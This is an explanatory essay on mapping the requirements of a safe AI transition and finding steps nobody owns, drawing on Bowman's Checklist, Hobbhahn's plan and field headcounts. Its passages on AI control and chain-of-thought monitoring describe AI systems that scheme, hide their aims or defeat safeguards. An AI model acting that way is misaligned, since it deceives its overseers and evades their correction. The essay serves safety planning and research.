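# Finding unowned steps in plans for a safe AI transition

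## What the method is and the background it needs

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. The people who do it work in companies, government bodies, universities and charities, and nobody assigns tasks across the field. Most pick a problem that suits their training or that a funder already supports, so their work may not cover everything that needs solving. One way to check is to list everything that has to go right and identify who is working on each item. Unowned steps are the items that have nobody working on them, or nobody who could succeed.

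A safe AI transition is the move from today's AI to systems that match or exceed people at most work, without a catastrophe or a lasting loss of human control.

### The five steps

1. Describe a good outcome, concretely enough that an observer could tell whether it had happened.
2. Derive its requirements. A requirement is a concrete condition that has to hold if a plan is to succeed. The way to find requirements is backchaining: reasoning backwards from the wanted outcome to what must be true just before it, then to what must be true before that, and so on down to actions that someone could take now.
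3. Find who works on each requirement, and with how many people and how much money. The result is a requirement map.
4. Test whether those people can deliver. An organisation can hold a requirement in name and lack the staff, money, skill, access or authority to meet it.
5. Act on what is left, by doing the work, paying for it, or getting a body that can do it to take it on.

Preventing the theft of model weights is a simple example. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A good outcome (step 1) presumably excludes criminal gangs and hostile states running the most capable systems that way, so keeping the weights from thieves is a requirement (step 2). A search for people working on it (step 3) finds security teams inside the companies, some government agencies and a few outside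 researchers. If it turns out that the security teams can stop criminals but not the intelligence service of a large state (step 4), the remaining gap is specifically defence against states, and somebody has to build it, fund it or make the companies adopt it (step 5).

An unowned step is a requirement that no person or organisation is working on at the scale it needs. Two researchers who spend one day a week on a problem that needs two hundred engineers do not own it, but a requirement that one good lawyer could meet in a year has an owner as soon as she starts. Neglectedness, a related idea, is the degree to which a problem receives fewer resources than it could use. A problem that is not neglected at all can still contain an unowned step. For example, hundreds of people might study how to make AI systems safe while nobody works on getting the most reluctant company to use what they find.

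### What the plans try to prevent, and who would carry them out

BlueDot, a non-profit that trains people for AI safety work, gives misalignment, misuse and concentration of power as the major categories of risk in its notes on strategy. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and may resist correction. Misuse means that a person uses a capable system to cause harm, for instance by getting instructions for building a biological weapon. Concentration of power means that a company, a faction or a government uses AI to dominate everyone else, and the system may be doing exactly what its operators tell it to do. An obedient model does not prevent a coup, so a plan can look complete for one danger and still have large gaps for another. BlueDot also found that even the best lists of risks tended to leave out harms that can occur when the systems are aligned and nobody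 using them is outright malicious, such as people slowly losing their influence over the economy and the state. Requirements drawn from such a list will not include what is needed to prevent the harms it leaves out.

In most industries, accidents reveal the missing steps. An aircraft crashes, investigators find that nobody was responsible for inspecting some part, and a regulator makes someone responsible. Google's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), explains that developers cannot wait for the most severe AI harms to happen before deciding how to mitigate them. Someone therefore has to find the missing steps in the plans beforehand.

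Much of what the plans call for would fall to four kinds of organisation. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models at any given time, and only they have full access to their own systems. Governments can compel others to act by passing laws and restricting chip exports, and they can sign agreements with each other. Third-party evaluators are independent of the developers and test models or audit safety practices, but they see only what a developer chooses to show them unless a law gives them more access. Philanthropic funders pay for research that companies and governments do not fund, and they can pay for safeguards but cannot require anyone to install them. BlueDot puts their giving to AI safety at more than $100 million a year.

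Different parties therefore have the access, authority, independence and money, so a requirement that calls for several of these at once has no obvious owner.

### Why a vital step can have no owner

Often a step has no owner because nobody profits from taking it. A company that prevents a theft or an accident pays the whole cost of prevention but keeps only part of the benefit, because most of the people it protects are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Economists call the benefit that goes to others an externality. The company has reason to buy protection only up to the value of its own likely losses, which is far too little when the harm could reach millions of people. Researchers can face a similar problem. They earn credit for a new method and much less for the two years of dull engineering needed to make it run in somebody else's data centre, so the method gets published and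 the engineering may never happen.

A step can also go unowned because it lies between two groups' responsibilities. Suppose technical researchers find a reliable way to keep a misaligned system under control. Someone still has to make sure every developer uses it, including those that are behind and in a hurry. The researchers would consider that policy work, while the policy specialists would be drafting other laws and waiting for a finished method to write into one. Both groups could do their jobs well for years without anyone being responsible for the handover.

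Some steps go unowned because everyone assumes someone else has taken them on. This probably happens most with requirements that sound important, because outsiders assume a government or large company has a department for them. People make the same assumption when an organisation's name is attached to a topic, even if the organisation has only one part-time employee and a website.

The remedy depends on why a step has no owner. If the cause is a false assumption, asking around may be enough to clear it up. If the step isn't profitable, noticing the problem won't fix it, and somebody has to fund the work or make it a legal duty. If the step falls between mandates, someone with the authority to widen one of them has to do so.

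### Where the method comes from

Planners have worked backwards from the futures they want for about fifty years. In the 1970s the energy analyst Amory Lovins started from a "soft" energy supply, based on efficiency and renewable sources, and worked back to the policies that would lead there. John Robinson named the approach in *Energy backcasting* (1982) and described it as setting policy goals, then determining how to meet them. In *Futures under glass* (1990), Robinson proposed it for environmental and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead. Mander et al. (2008), writing about energy policy, contrast backcasting with prospective scenarios, which extend present drivers to show where a country will end up. They note that most scenarios are prospective.

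The version of backcasting closest to the search for unowned steps is one for businesses. In *Backcasting sustainable development the natural step*, Holmberg has a firm define the conditions for a sustainable society, analyse its current activities and competences against them, envisage future possibilities, and only then look for flexible strategies that link the present to the wanted future. Much of this procedure also applies to a safe AI transition. But a firm can decide to change its own activities, whereas AI safety is a field of many organisations with no common management, so finding out who is responsible for each condition becomes a separate task.

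Backchaining originated separately in early AI research. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, described the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic. One of its methods was backward chaining. If the task is to prove that *a* implies *c*, and the program already has the theorem that *b* implies *c*, then it only needs to prove that *a* implies *b*, which becomes the new task. The program adds this task to a list and applies all its methods to it, producing a tree of subproblems that starts from the goal. Given the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, and allowed to reuse each theorem it had proved, the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. About half the proofs took under a minute. The main exhaustive search that Newell and colleagues devised as an alternative would have taken hundreds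 or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in a few minutes.

In that work, proving that *a* implies *b* is enough to reach the goal, but it may not be necessary, because a different known theorem would have produced a different subproblem. Requirements in planning likewise depend on the plan. For example, "nobody steals the weights" is a requirement of any plan in which a few careful developers stay ahead of everyone else, but not of a plan in which all developers publish their weights.

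Backward reasoning also runs into dead ends. When asked to prove that *p* implies *p*, the program at one point derived the subproblem "prove *p*", which is hopeless because *p* can be any statement, true or false. A planner who derives "every government trusts every other" has reached a similar dead end and should return to an earlier goal and look for another way to reach it.

And intermediate results can matter enormously. With all the earlier theorems in memory, the program proved one particular theorem in about ten seconds. With only the axioms it failed. With the axioms and a single helpful theorem it succeeded in fifteen minutes. The search for unowned steps supposes something like this about AI safety, that one missing intermediate result can stop people who are otherwise well equipped. (It is only an analogy. A proved theorem stays proved, while a security team can lose its budget.)

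Newell and Simon later developed means-ends analysis, in which a problem solver compares the present state with the goal, identifies a difference between them, and looks for an action that reduces it. A requirement map is based on a similar comparison between the effort a plan calls for and the effort that exists.

A related exercise, used by charities and aid agencies, is called a theory of change. Carol Weiss and other evaluators of American community programmes popularised it in the 1990s. A programme's staff write out the conditions that should link their activities to the intended result, and an evaluator can then check each link. A theory of change usually belongs to one organisation, and links that depend on outsiders tend to appear in it as assumptions. Someone searching for unowned steps checks who, if anyone, is making those assumptions true.

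The method's last ancestor is the framework of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Funders and career advisers in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources, use it to compare causes by how much is at stake, how few resources the problem receives relative to what it could use, and how much progress extra effort would make. Neglectedness counts in a problem's favour because the first people to work on it usually take the most fruitful tasks, so each additional person tends to add less. But neglectedness alone is a poor guide, since a task may be neglected because nobody can do it or because it doesn't need doing. The framework is often used to compare whole causes, such as AI and malaria. The search for unowned steps applies the same reasoning to each requirement within a single cause.

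### Other places to start

Many people start from what they are good at. BlueDot describes a version of this for a whole field, borrowed from business strategy. The field lists its strengths (money, a supply of trained people, public concern about AI) and the weak points of the harm it wants to stop (chips pass through very few companies, so a harmful actor would be easy to cut off), then looks for strengths it can apply to those weak points. BlueDot says this can produce very high-impact ideas, but they tend to be isolated and don't form a plan. A biologist who asks what biologists can do about AI is doing the same thing on a smaller scale. Starting from skills makes sense because people do better work at what they are good at, and any gap must eventually go to someone with the skills to fill it. But this approach cannot identify a requirement that nobody involved has the skills to meet.

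Others begin from a favoured research agenda. Every agenda comes with a story of what goes wrong without it. For example, if we cannot read an AI system's reasoning, we will miss its deceptions, so we need interpretability research. Such stories are easy to tell and may well be true. *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future* proposes checking them by backchaining from the good outcome to the work until at least one concrete scenario connects the two. The scenario will almost certainly not come true, since every added detail makes it less probable, but a person who cannot think of even one should worry. This is a good test of whether a piece of work has a place in some plan, but it does not show whether anyone owns the plan's other steps.

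Another approach is to start from the dangers and look for ways to block each one. Disasters are easier to describe in detail than successes, and breaking any one link in the chain of events leading to a disaster stops that chain. BlueDot tried this before working backwards from success. It started with about five major risks, which led to roughly 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of interventions. Many of the interventions were small fixes that conflicted with one another. Milestones derived from a good outcome gave clearer direction, and different groups could each "own" one, although the milestones overlapped in time more than BlueDot had first expected. Blocking dangers one at a time is probably most useful to people who think AI will go well unless something specific goes wrong. Closing off one route to disaster is only slightly reassuring to people who expect AI to go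 badly by default.

### When the method is useful

The Sustainable Brands trade article *Backcasting a roadmap to transformational change* recommends backcasting for complex problems that affect many sectors, where small improvements will not be enough, the market fails to deal with externalities, and the dominant trends are part of the problem. This is practitioners' advice rather than a research finding, but the transition to advanced AI fits the description fairly well.

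Looking for unowned steps also requires a plan too large for any one person to see all of it, because a team of six that runs its entire project already knows what it has left undone.

An unowned step is also more serious if the plan has no way around it. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* reads Google's plan as a series of at least eight conditions, all of which must hold. If eight conditions each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all held would be about 43%. One unowned step can make such a plan fail. The essay argues for plans with several routes, each of which still works when the conditions for another fail. It credits Google with doing some of this, because the company plans to train models that do not pursue misaligned goals and, separately, to limit the harm if one does. When a plan has several good routes, an unowned step on one of them may be tolerable,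 and filling it may be a poor use of scarce people.

Finally, people must agree on at least part of what counts as success. Published lists of requirements, such as Sam Bowman's *The Checklist*, each assume some picture of a good outcome. BlueDot describes several. In one, a global agreement stops anyone from building human-level AI. In another, a single leading developer operates under strong democratic institutions. In a third, two or three major powers advance slowly and none can gain a decisive lead. Advocates of all three could want better protection for model weights and a reliable way to check that other parties keep their promises. Requirements like these can go on a shared list, and people who disagree about much else can still usefully ask who owns them. But a single developer with a lead that no one can overcome is the good outcome in the second picture and the thing to prevent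 in the third, so advocates of the two would disagree about whether anyone should be working towards it.

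## Writing out what must go right

A requirement map starts as a list. The list can have four layers: the future one wants, the main threats to it, the developments that would counter those threats, and the actions people could take now to bring those developments about.

Suppose we want a future in which people still make meaningful choices about their own lives and societies can still improve themselves. The threats to it include weapons built with AI, a seizure of power, and a gradual loss of influence as machines replace the labour that gives people bargaining power. Having many AI systems, each serving a different person or community so that none dominates, might help with the last two threats. But it makes the weapons threat worse, because some of those people will want to hurt others. The third layer therefore also needs a society that can withstand attacks, for example because DNA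 suppliers screen their orders and programming tools produce secure software. Somebody has to build the screening system and the tools, so that work goes in the fourth layer.

A planner can easily skip the third layer and go straight from a fear to a favourite project, but then has no way to tell whether the project would be enough.

### Reasoning back from superhuman AI

Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote *The Checklist* in September 2024 to set out what Anthropic or a similar developer would have to accomplish. He sorted the goals by how capable the developer's best models are. Nineteen are for a preparation period, and six more apply once the models can replace a person in any job people can do remotely, including AI research. He listed no goals for the last period, when the models are broadly superhuman, because he hoped a developer would have no major decisions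 left to make by then.

Read from the end, the list is a good example of backchaining:

1. Broadly superhuman systems could quickly defeat a developer's safety and security measures if they were misaligned. So before anyone builds them, somebody has to solve the core problems of alignment completely, or at least guarantee that the systems accept correction.
2. Bowman expects AI systems at about human level to do most of that research. Those systems have to produce useful work without anything going badly wrong.
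3. That takes training methods that make the systems mostly trustworthy, safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if a system tried to cause it, and security that keeps thieves from copying the weights and disabling the safeguards.
4. Other people need grounds for believing that all this works. The developer has to write safety cases, which are reports that present evidence that a system is safe under particular circumstances, and someone independent has to judge them.
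5. Some of the work can start immediately. Researchers can build toy misaligned systems and see whether these get past the safeguards, and they can try out evaluations one stage before anyone needs them.

Bowman also proposes that the developer keep a few draft safety cases at all times and rank research projects by how likely each is to contribute to one. A gap in a draft is then a missing requirement that takes little effort to find.

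A list can include a necessary step but schedule it too late. Bowman wants early human-level systems to be secure against everyone except the most sophisticated state attackers. He adds security against those attackers later, when the systems are visibly close to improving themselves at great speed. But by his definition, the early systems can already replace AI researchers. A state that stole one could greatly speed up its own AI programme, so the strongest protection is arguably required as soon as such a system exists.

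### Who the plan is for

Bowman was writing for a developer, and most of his goals are things a developer can do. He acknowledged that Anthropic can support society's defences against AI-enabled attacks but lacks the expertise, authority and legitimacy to handle problems on that scale alone. He also wrote that widely respected outside organisations competent to judge safety cases are urgently needed, and that Anthropic could not directly meet this need. These organisations must have no conflict of interest with the companies they judge, so a company can do very little to create them.

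Other planners started with a different actor or amount of time and arrived at different lists. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn imagined an AI company that expects to build human-level AI by 2027, promises to follow whatever plan he gives it, and will accept a delay of at most three months. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which studies scheming, where an AI system hides its aims while pursuing them. He considered existing lists, including Bowman's, insufficient for the stakes, though he granted that Bowman had not intended a full plan.

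For such a company, Hobbhahn reduced the list to two minimum requirements. By the time an AI system can replace a top researcher, the company must have secured its model weights and algorithmic secrets to at least the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. The first system that greatly speeds up alignment research, perhaps tenfold, must also not be scheming successfully. If both requirements are met, the company can use that system to work out how to make its successor safe.

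The rest of his plan is mostly meant to meet the second requirement. He wants developers to preserve a "chain of thought", the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, that people can read and that reflects the model's real reasons. He would accept double the cost in ordinary uses, and up to five times the cost in high-stakes ones, to keep it. Developers should monitor that reasoning automatically. They should also practise what Redwood Research calls control, which means assuming the model is scheming and finding ways to keep it useful while preventing it from doing harm. They also need to learn when and why models scheme, and to test whether their defences work. He gives lower priority to interpretability, better alignment training and a safety-first company culture. He thinks they matter, but that two or three years is too short to depend on a breakthrough in any of them.

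Hobbhahn's plan leaves out a good deal, some of which he listed himself as assumptions: that company leaders are trustworthy enough to use the first such system for safety research, that no war derails the project, that international governance is good enough, and that no other government sabotages the training. Somebody would have to make each of these true. He left them out to keep the plan minimal, which is reasonable, but anyone who treated his list as complete would overlook the work that diplomats need to do.

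A commenter named Akash noticed this. He described the plan as one for a world in which governments do not get involved and technical tools are the main hope. A plan built around government would, he wrote, include:

- demonstrations of dangerous capabilities;
- named people who practise explaining misalignment to senior policymakers;
- preparation for emergencies;
- an agreed course of action for the companies that are behind if one developer gains an unbeatable lead;
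- proposals ready for the day when governments become much more worried.

Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see somebody write that plan. Another commenter pointed out that the plan stops at the first aligned system and does not cover what happens when other people steal or reproduce it.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course, started with governments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways states might respond to advanced AI and lists research questions for each. In one, the United States races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. Organising the list by scenario shows that a question can be vital in one future and irrelevant in another. But a research question is not quite a requirement,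 because someone could answer it perfectly in a paper that no official reads, and the world would be no safer. Six months later, the same MIRI team produced a draft treaty, which is closer to a requirement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research.

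The most detailed attempt to work from a good outcome is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The Project calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor, the scenario depends on a joint regime in which both countries control the supply of new AI chips, know where existing ones are, and put nearly all of them in data centres that each side can inspect.

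*AI 2040* assumes that America acts wisely and has every other country behave as it plausibly would. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot assume the political change on which the policy depends. He reports that individual authors gave the plan only a 3–15% chance of happening. The criticism is fair if the scenario is a forecast of what would work. But the scenario is still useful as a source of requirements, because "an American president who wants this agreement" can go on the list as a requirement with a low chance of being met and no obvious owner.

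### Cutting and wording the items

These lists vary widely in how finely they divide the work. Hobbhahn has two top-level requirements and says that each section of his plan could be a fifty-page report, while Bowman has twenty-five goals. For finding unowned steps, it is sensible to stop dividing once a single organisation could take on an item and an outsider could tell whether it had succeeded. "Security" is too coarse. Stealing model weights requires copying an enormous file, whereas an algorithmic secret may fit in a few sentences that a departing employee remembers. Bowman and Hobbhahn both separate the two, and a team that protects the weights well may be doing almost nothing to protect the secrets. "A full team at every developer that builds and runs monitors", one of Hobbhahn's requests, is about the right size, and dividing it further would produce a team's weekly tasks.

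It is better to describe something that must exist than an absence, such as "no misaligned superintelligence", because nobody can be hired to produce an absence. Bowman's outside adjudicators are a good model because he also says what success would look like. People of all political leanings would trust these organisations so widely that a developer who avoided all of them would look suspicious. He also has a useful test for safety rules. If another company adopted the rules and put someone in charge who thought the whole subject was mostly nonsense, well-written rules would still make the company behave safely, or at least make it fail in public.

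Each item should also have a date or a stage. Hobbhahn points out that some security measures take years to develop and will be missing when developers automate their research unless somebody starts on them long before they seem necessary. An item can also have an end date. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the two governments have only a decade or two to use their agreement. *Introducing Plan A* gives several reasons: arms-control treaties tend to collapse, a side that hid about 1.5% of its chips could eventually build something dangerous with them, and the hardware needed for dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper. "An agreement that lasts until alignment is solved" is therefore a much harder requirement to meet than "an agreement".

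Finally, some items can replace each other, and a list that doesn't show this makes a plan look more fragile than it is. Hobbhahn handles this well in one place. If models' written reasoning stays readable, monitoring it is the main defence and control is the backup; if it becomes unreadable, the two swap roles. On a requirement map, these would go under a heading such as "at least one of", separate from the items the plan needs in every case.

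He also found an inconsistency in his own plan that other planners should probably look for in theirs. A company that refuses to pause for more than three months may well refuse to pay extra for readable reasoning.

### Which gap matters most

A small calculation helps to decide where effort should go. Take a plan with five requirements that hold or fail independently, with chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. (The numbers are purely illustrative.) If the plan needs all five, its chance of success is the product:

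0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.16

Several changes to the plan are possible:

| Change | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| Raise one of the 0.9s to 1.0 | 0.17 |
| Raise the 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.21 |
| Raise the 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Add an independent substitute for the weakest item, also with a chance of 0.3 | 0.26 |
| Add a substitute that fails whenever the weakest item fails | 0.16 |

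In general, raising an item's chance from *p* to *p* + *d* multiplies the plan's chance by 1 + *d*/*p*. Adding ten percentage points to the 0.3 item therefore raises the plan's chance three times as much as adding them to a 0.9 item. This is the main reason to look for badly neglected steps instead of perfecting the ones that are going well.

A weak item isn't necessarily the best one to work on, since it may be weak because it is hard. If ten people could raise one item's probability from 0.9 to 1.0, and it would take fifty to raise another's from 0.3 to 0.4, each of the ten would add more to the plan's chances than each of the fifty.

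The substitutes in the table show why it matters whether two defences fail together. A second route with only a 0.3 chance of working is as good as a large improvement to the first if its failures are independent, but it adds nothing if both routes fail for the same reason. Hobbhahn admits that his plan mostly stacks defences without evidence about whether they fail together. He would like experiments on, for example, whether monitors that read a model's output miss the same cases as simple detectors that read its internal activity.

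Requirements can also depend on each other. At one extreme, whenever the weakest requirement holds, the other four do too, so the plan's chance of success is 0.3 and making a 0.9 requirement certain would not raise it. At the other extreme, the requirements compete, for example for the same few security engineers, and the plan's chance could fall below 0.16, even to zero.

Probably more often, several items share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that governments come to take the danger seriously. If they do, the weakest item has a 0.55 chance of success and one of the 0.8 items is certain to succeed. If they don't, those chances are 0.05 and 0.6. On average each item is exactly as likely to succeed as before, but the plan's chance of success is now about 0.19, because the two items tend to succeed together. Raising the chance that governments take the danger seriously from 0.5 to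 0.7 brings the plan's chance to about 0.26. That is as much as the best single improvement in the table achieves, even though government concern wasn't one of the five requirements, so it is worth checking what the items on a list have in common.

All such figures deserve suspicion, partly because they depend on how finely the planner divides the list. A planner might give security as a whole a 0.8 chance of success, then split it into five parts, give each a 0.9 chance, and multiply to get 0.59, even though the security itself hasn't changed. A developer who gets four parts right is very likely to get the fifth right too, so the chance given to each later part should assume that the earlier ones succeeded. The product is useful for comparing changes to a plan, but it is a poor estimate of whether humanity survives.

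### Working back from success, or breaking a story of failure

By contrast, when a disaster depends on several events all happening, preventing any one of them is enough to avert it. If a disaster needs four independent events, each with a probability of 0.8, its probability is about 0.41. Reducing the probability of one event to 0.1 lowers the probability of the disaster to about 0.05.

This makes failure stories attractive to work with. They also encourage people to consider several solutions, whereas reasoning back from success can lead a planner to fixate on one route. Take the common argument that AI systems will come to pursue long-term goals because training rewards them for it, that the goals will be wrong because developers have poor tools for conveying what people want, and that companies will deploy the systems anyway because it is profitable. The commercial pressure looks hard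 to remove, but the earlier steps are less certain, and each suggests research. Researchers could study whether developers can design training that does not reward the pursuit of goals, whether they can keep a system's goals narrow, and whether some simple goal would be safe.

There are many possible disaster stories, so making each one unlikely may not be enough. If ten independent disasters each have a 0.05 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is still about 0.4. A story can also be convincing but wrong about the mechanism. Someone who fears that an AI system will rewrite its own code may build excellent safeguards against that, while the actual danger comes from what the system learned in training.

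The two approaches probably work best together. Once there is a list of requirements, one can suppose that every item holds but the outcome is still terrible, and try to explain how. This is quick to do with Hobbhahn's two minimum requirements. The weights could be safe and the AI researcher honest, and the company's leaders could still use that AI to take over the country. The list therefore needs an item about the leaders.

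### Plan or playbook

Calling a step a requirement implies that the plan fails without it. Hobbhahn wrote that any plan without his whole top layer would very likely end in catastrophe, which Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought was an overstatement. Shah gave the example of a developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable and monitors it, but omits other forms of control as a second line of defence. Taken literally, Hobbhahn's claim means that this developer would very likely cause a catastrophe. Shah found it hard to see how anyone could believe that and still expect the full plan to work. He thought readable reasoning plus monitoring would very likely be enough to stop the first AI to work as an alignment researcher from scheming successfully. He also thought the world might get by with weaker security than Hobbhahn demanded, even if only by luck. He did not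 object to the actions themselves, since an action can reduce risk without being necessary.

Hobbhahn conceded the point. He replied that he should have said omitting these things clearly creates more risk than he would accept, or thinks humanity should accept, a threshold far below certain catastrophe.

So "required" can mean that the plan fails without an item, or that the risk without it is too high to tolerate, and which one it means affects how much filling a gap is worth. In the example with five requirements, suppose there is still an even chance of getting by without the weakest item if it fails. The plan's chance of success is then about 0.34 instead of 0.16, and raising the weakest item's chance from 0.3 to 0.5 adds about 0.05, half of what it added before. That gap is still worth filling, but filling another may now be worth more.

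Some people go further and prefer a playbook to a plan, meaning they would try several approaches and do more of whatever works. Starting a company requires a plan because a company certainly won't start if nobody does anything, but there may be a fair chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe even if the safety field hardly grows. Four candidate approaches are alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. A modest success at any of them helps a little. Voluntary standards full of loopholes still give companies a reason to be more careful, and security that only slows a thief down may gain several months. A big enough success at one of the first three might avert catastrophe even if the others go badly.

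The disagreement is mainly about how things go by default. People who expect disaster by default have little use for a playbook, meaning a collection of helpful measures, because they think several specific things have to go right and most will not happen unaided. People who think the default is fairly good can let everyone choose the measures that suit them. Either side can use a list of who is working on what. But if nobody chooses an unpopular task, people following a plan have to persuade somebody to do it, while under a playbook the gap only lowers the odds of success somewhat.

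## Counting the people and money on each requirement

After the requirements are listed, the next step is to record the number of people and the amount of money on each one. People are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount of work split among part-time workers.

The first step is to define who counts, precisely enough that two people could go through the same staff list and get similar answers. "Builds or tests monitors that would catch a misaligned model inside a frontier developer" is a much better definition than "works on AI safety", which is too loose. The next step is to list every organisation that might employ such people, preferably from two directories compiled independently, since any one directory will miss some. The last step is to estimate each organisation's staff and the share of their time spent on the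 requirement. An institute with 40 employees, 30 of them researchers, contributes 10 full-time equivalents (FTEs) if a third of its research is on the requirement. The same steps apply to budgets.

The last step is to give each estimate a low and a high value, then add up the lows and the highs separately. This gives too wide a range if the errors are unrelated, but they are often related, since someone who overlooks academics in one count is likely to overlook them in the others.

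### A count of the whole field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the main public count. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 FTEs were doing technical AI safety work and about 500 were doing non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn and publications and made an "intuitive guess" at the number for each. For the large AI companies, he relied mainly on research agendas and publications, and counted only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability (the study of how models work internally).

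He assigned each organisation to one category. Adding up his technical table by category, without the three groups he marks as closed, gives:

| Category | FTEs | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | Google DeepMind 30, Apart Research 30 |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic 40, Goodfire 29 |
| Evaluations | 100 | UK AI Security Institute 50, METR 31, Apollo Research 19 |
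| Safety of large language models | 82 | OpenAI 15 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | David Krueger's group 15 |
| AI security | 21 | Realm Labs 6, Palisade Research 6 |
| AI control | 11 | Redwood Research 10, Luthien 1 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) | 8 | Dovetail Research 5 |
| Everything else | 41 | Vincent Conitzer's group 8 |
| **Total** | **604** | |

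AI control is the obvious candidate for a gap, with 11 people against 100 for evaluations, though the 11 is probably too low. The table puts all 40 of Anthropic's people under interpretability and all 30 of DeepMind's under miscellaneous research, so anyone at either company who works on control is missing from the control row. Nearly a third of the field is in the miscellaneous category, which doesn't correspond to any requirement.

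The security row is even less useful for finding out who protects model weights. Its 21 people work at small specialist organisations, but most of the staff who guard a developer's weights work in its own security department. McAleese's count leaves them out because it covers safety researchers.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is organised by research agenda, which avoids putting a whole company in one category, and it gives an FTE estimate for each agenda. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of them. The page on "pragmatic interpretability", which uses simple interpretability tools on concrete safety problems, lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers among the people involved. Neither can be spending much of the week on it, so the number of names on such a page would be a poor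 estimate of FTEs.

### Checking the count

Several readers corrected McAleese's figures for organisations they knew. The table lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 10, but a member put its technical staff at about 18. It lists Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant, which would make it about 6. With these corrections, the two entries add up to about 24 instead of 35. The errors partly cancel out in the total, but on a requirement map the two groups would be on different rows, and both rows would be badly wrong.

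Another reader noticed that the first edition listed Apart Research twice, at 10 and at 40. McAleese called this a mistake, and his corrected table lists it once, at 30.

Missing organisations are harder to spot than wrong numbers. The member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that the table leaves out academics who work on safety without using the label, and many Chinese groups, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. He suggested describing the result as the number of people at AI safety organisations, and McAleese agreed that this was what he had measured. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese had also said he suspected safety work had grown faster in universities than in new organisations.

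The growth since 2022 is also less certain than it looks. In the 2025 table, organisations that existed in 2022 account for 386 FTEs at their present sizes. If they were the same size in 2022, technical safety grew by a bit more than half in three years instead of doubling. But 386 is too high for 2022, because McAleese's model assumes that every organisation has had its current staff since it was founded, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. The true growth is probably between the two estimates. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years and inferred that the current count is 50–100% too low, which would put the real number of technical FTEs between 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that the change came partly from including more organisations and partly from the new model, so only some of it is evidence of undercounting.

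Two counts that agree are reassuring only if they are independent. A reader commenting on McAleese's 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, noted that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had also arrived at 300. As far as the reader could tell, the organisation's figure came entirely from one database, AI Watch.

As of late 2026, there doesn't seem to be a newer count as broad as this one. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate that the people focused on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people. That is well above the 90 people McAleese lists as technical staff at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together. The two may be counting different jobs, since a company's safety staff also includes people who enforce its usage rules.

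### "Almost nobody", or a few hundred

Nguyen and Barnett wrote in *PSA* (June 2026) that almost nobody was working on alignment. They had been talking to someone who assumed that much of the safety community was trying to work out how to align superintelligent AI. They knew of such work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is pursuing a research bet by its founder Paul Christiano; probably at Sequent, a newly announced organisation; in parts of DeepMind; and among some scattered academics and independent researchers. They classed evaluations, control and policy as indirect work. They later decided the title was needlessly provocative and changed it to "Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment".

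A commenter in the *PSA* discussion, apparently Christiano, estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work (another commenter credits him by name with the rebuttal). He included people who study how to supervise systems that are hard to check, how training generalises, and what happens inside models. He argued that many of these techniques will probably remain important as systems become more powerful. He also suggested that the best way to work on alignment might be to build deliberately misaligned models and study them, which Nguyen and Barnett had thought should perhaps count in part.

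Christiano had little to gain from the wider definition. ARC qualifies under either definition, and he complained in *Returning to ARC* that the safety community undervalues the kind of research ARC does.

McAleese's table can support either answer, though it is nine months older than the dispute. ARC and the agent foundations groups have 12 FTEs between them, plus an unknown share of DeepMind's 30. Adding interpretability, language-model safety, reinforcement-learning safety and value learning brings the total to 248. The choice of definition therefore changes the total by a factor of about twenty, far more than any error readers found in the table.

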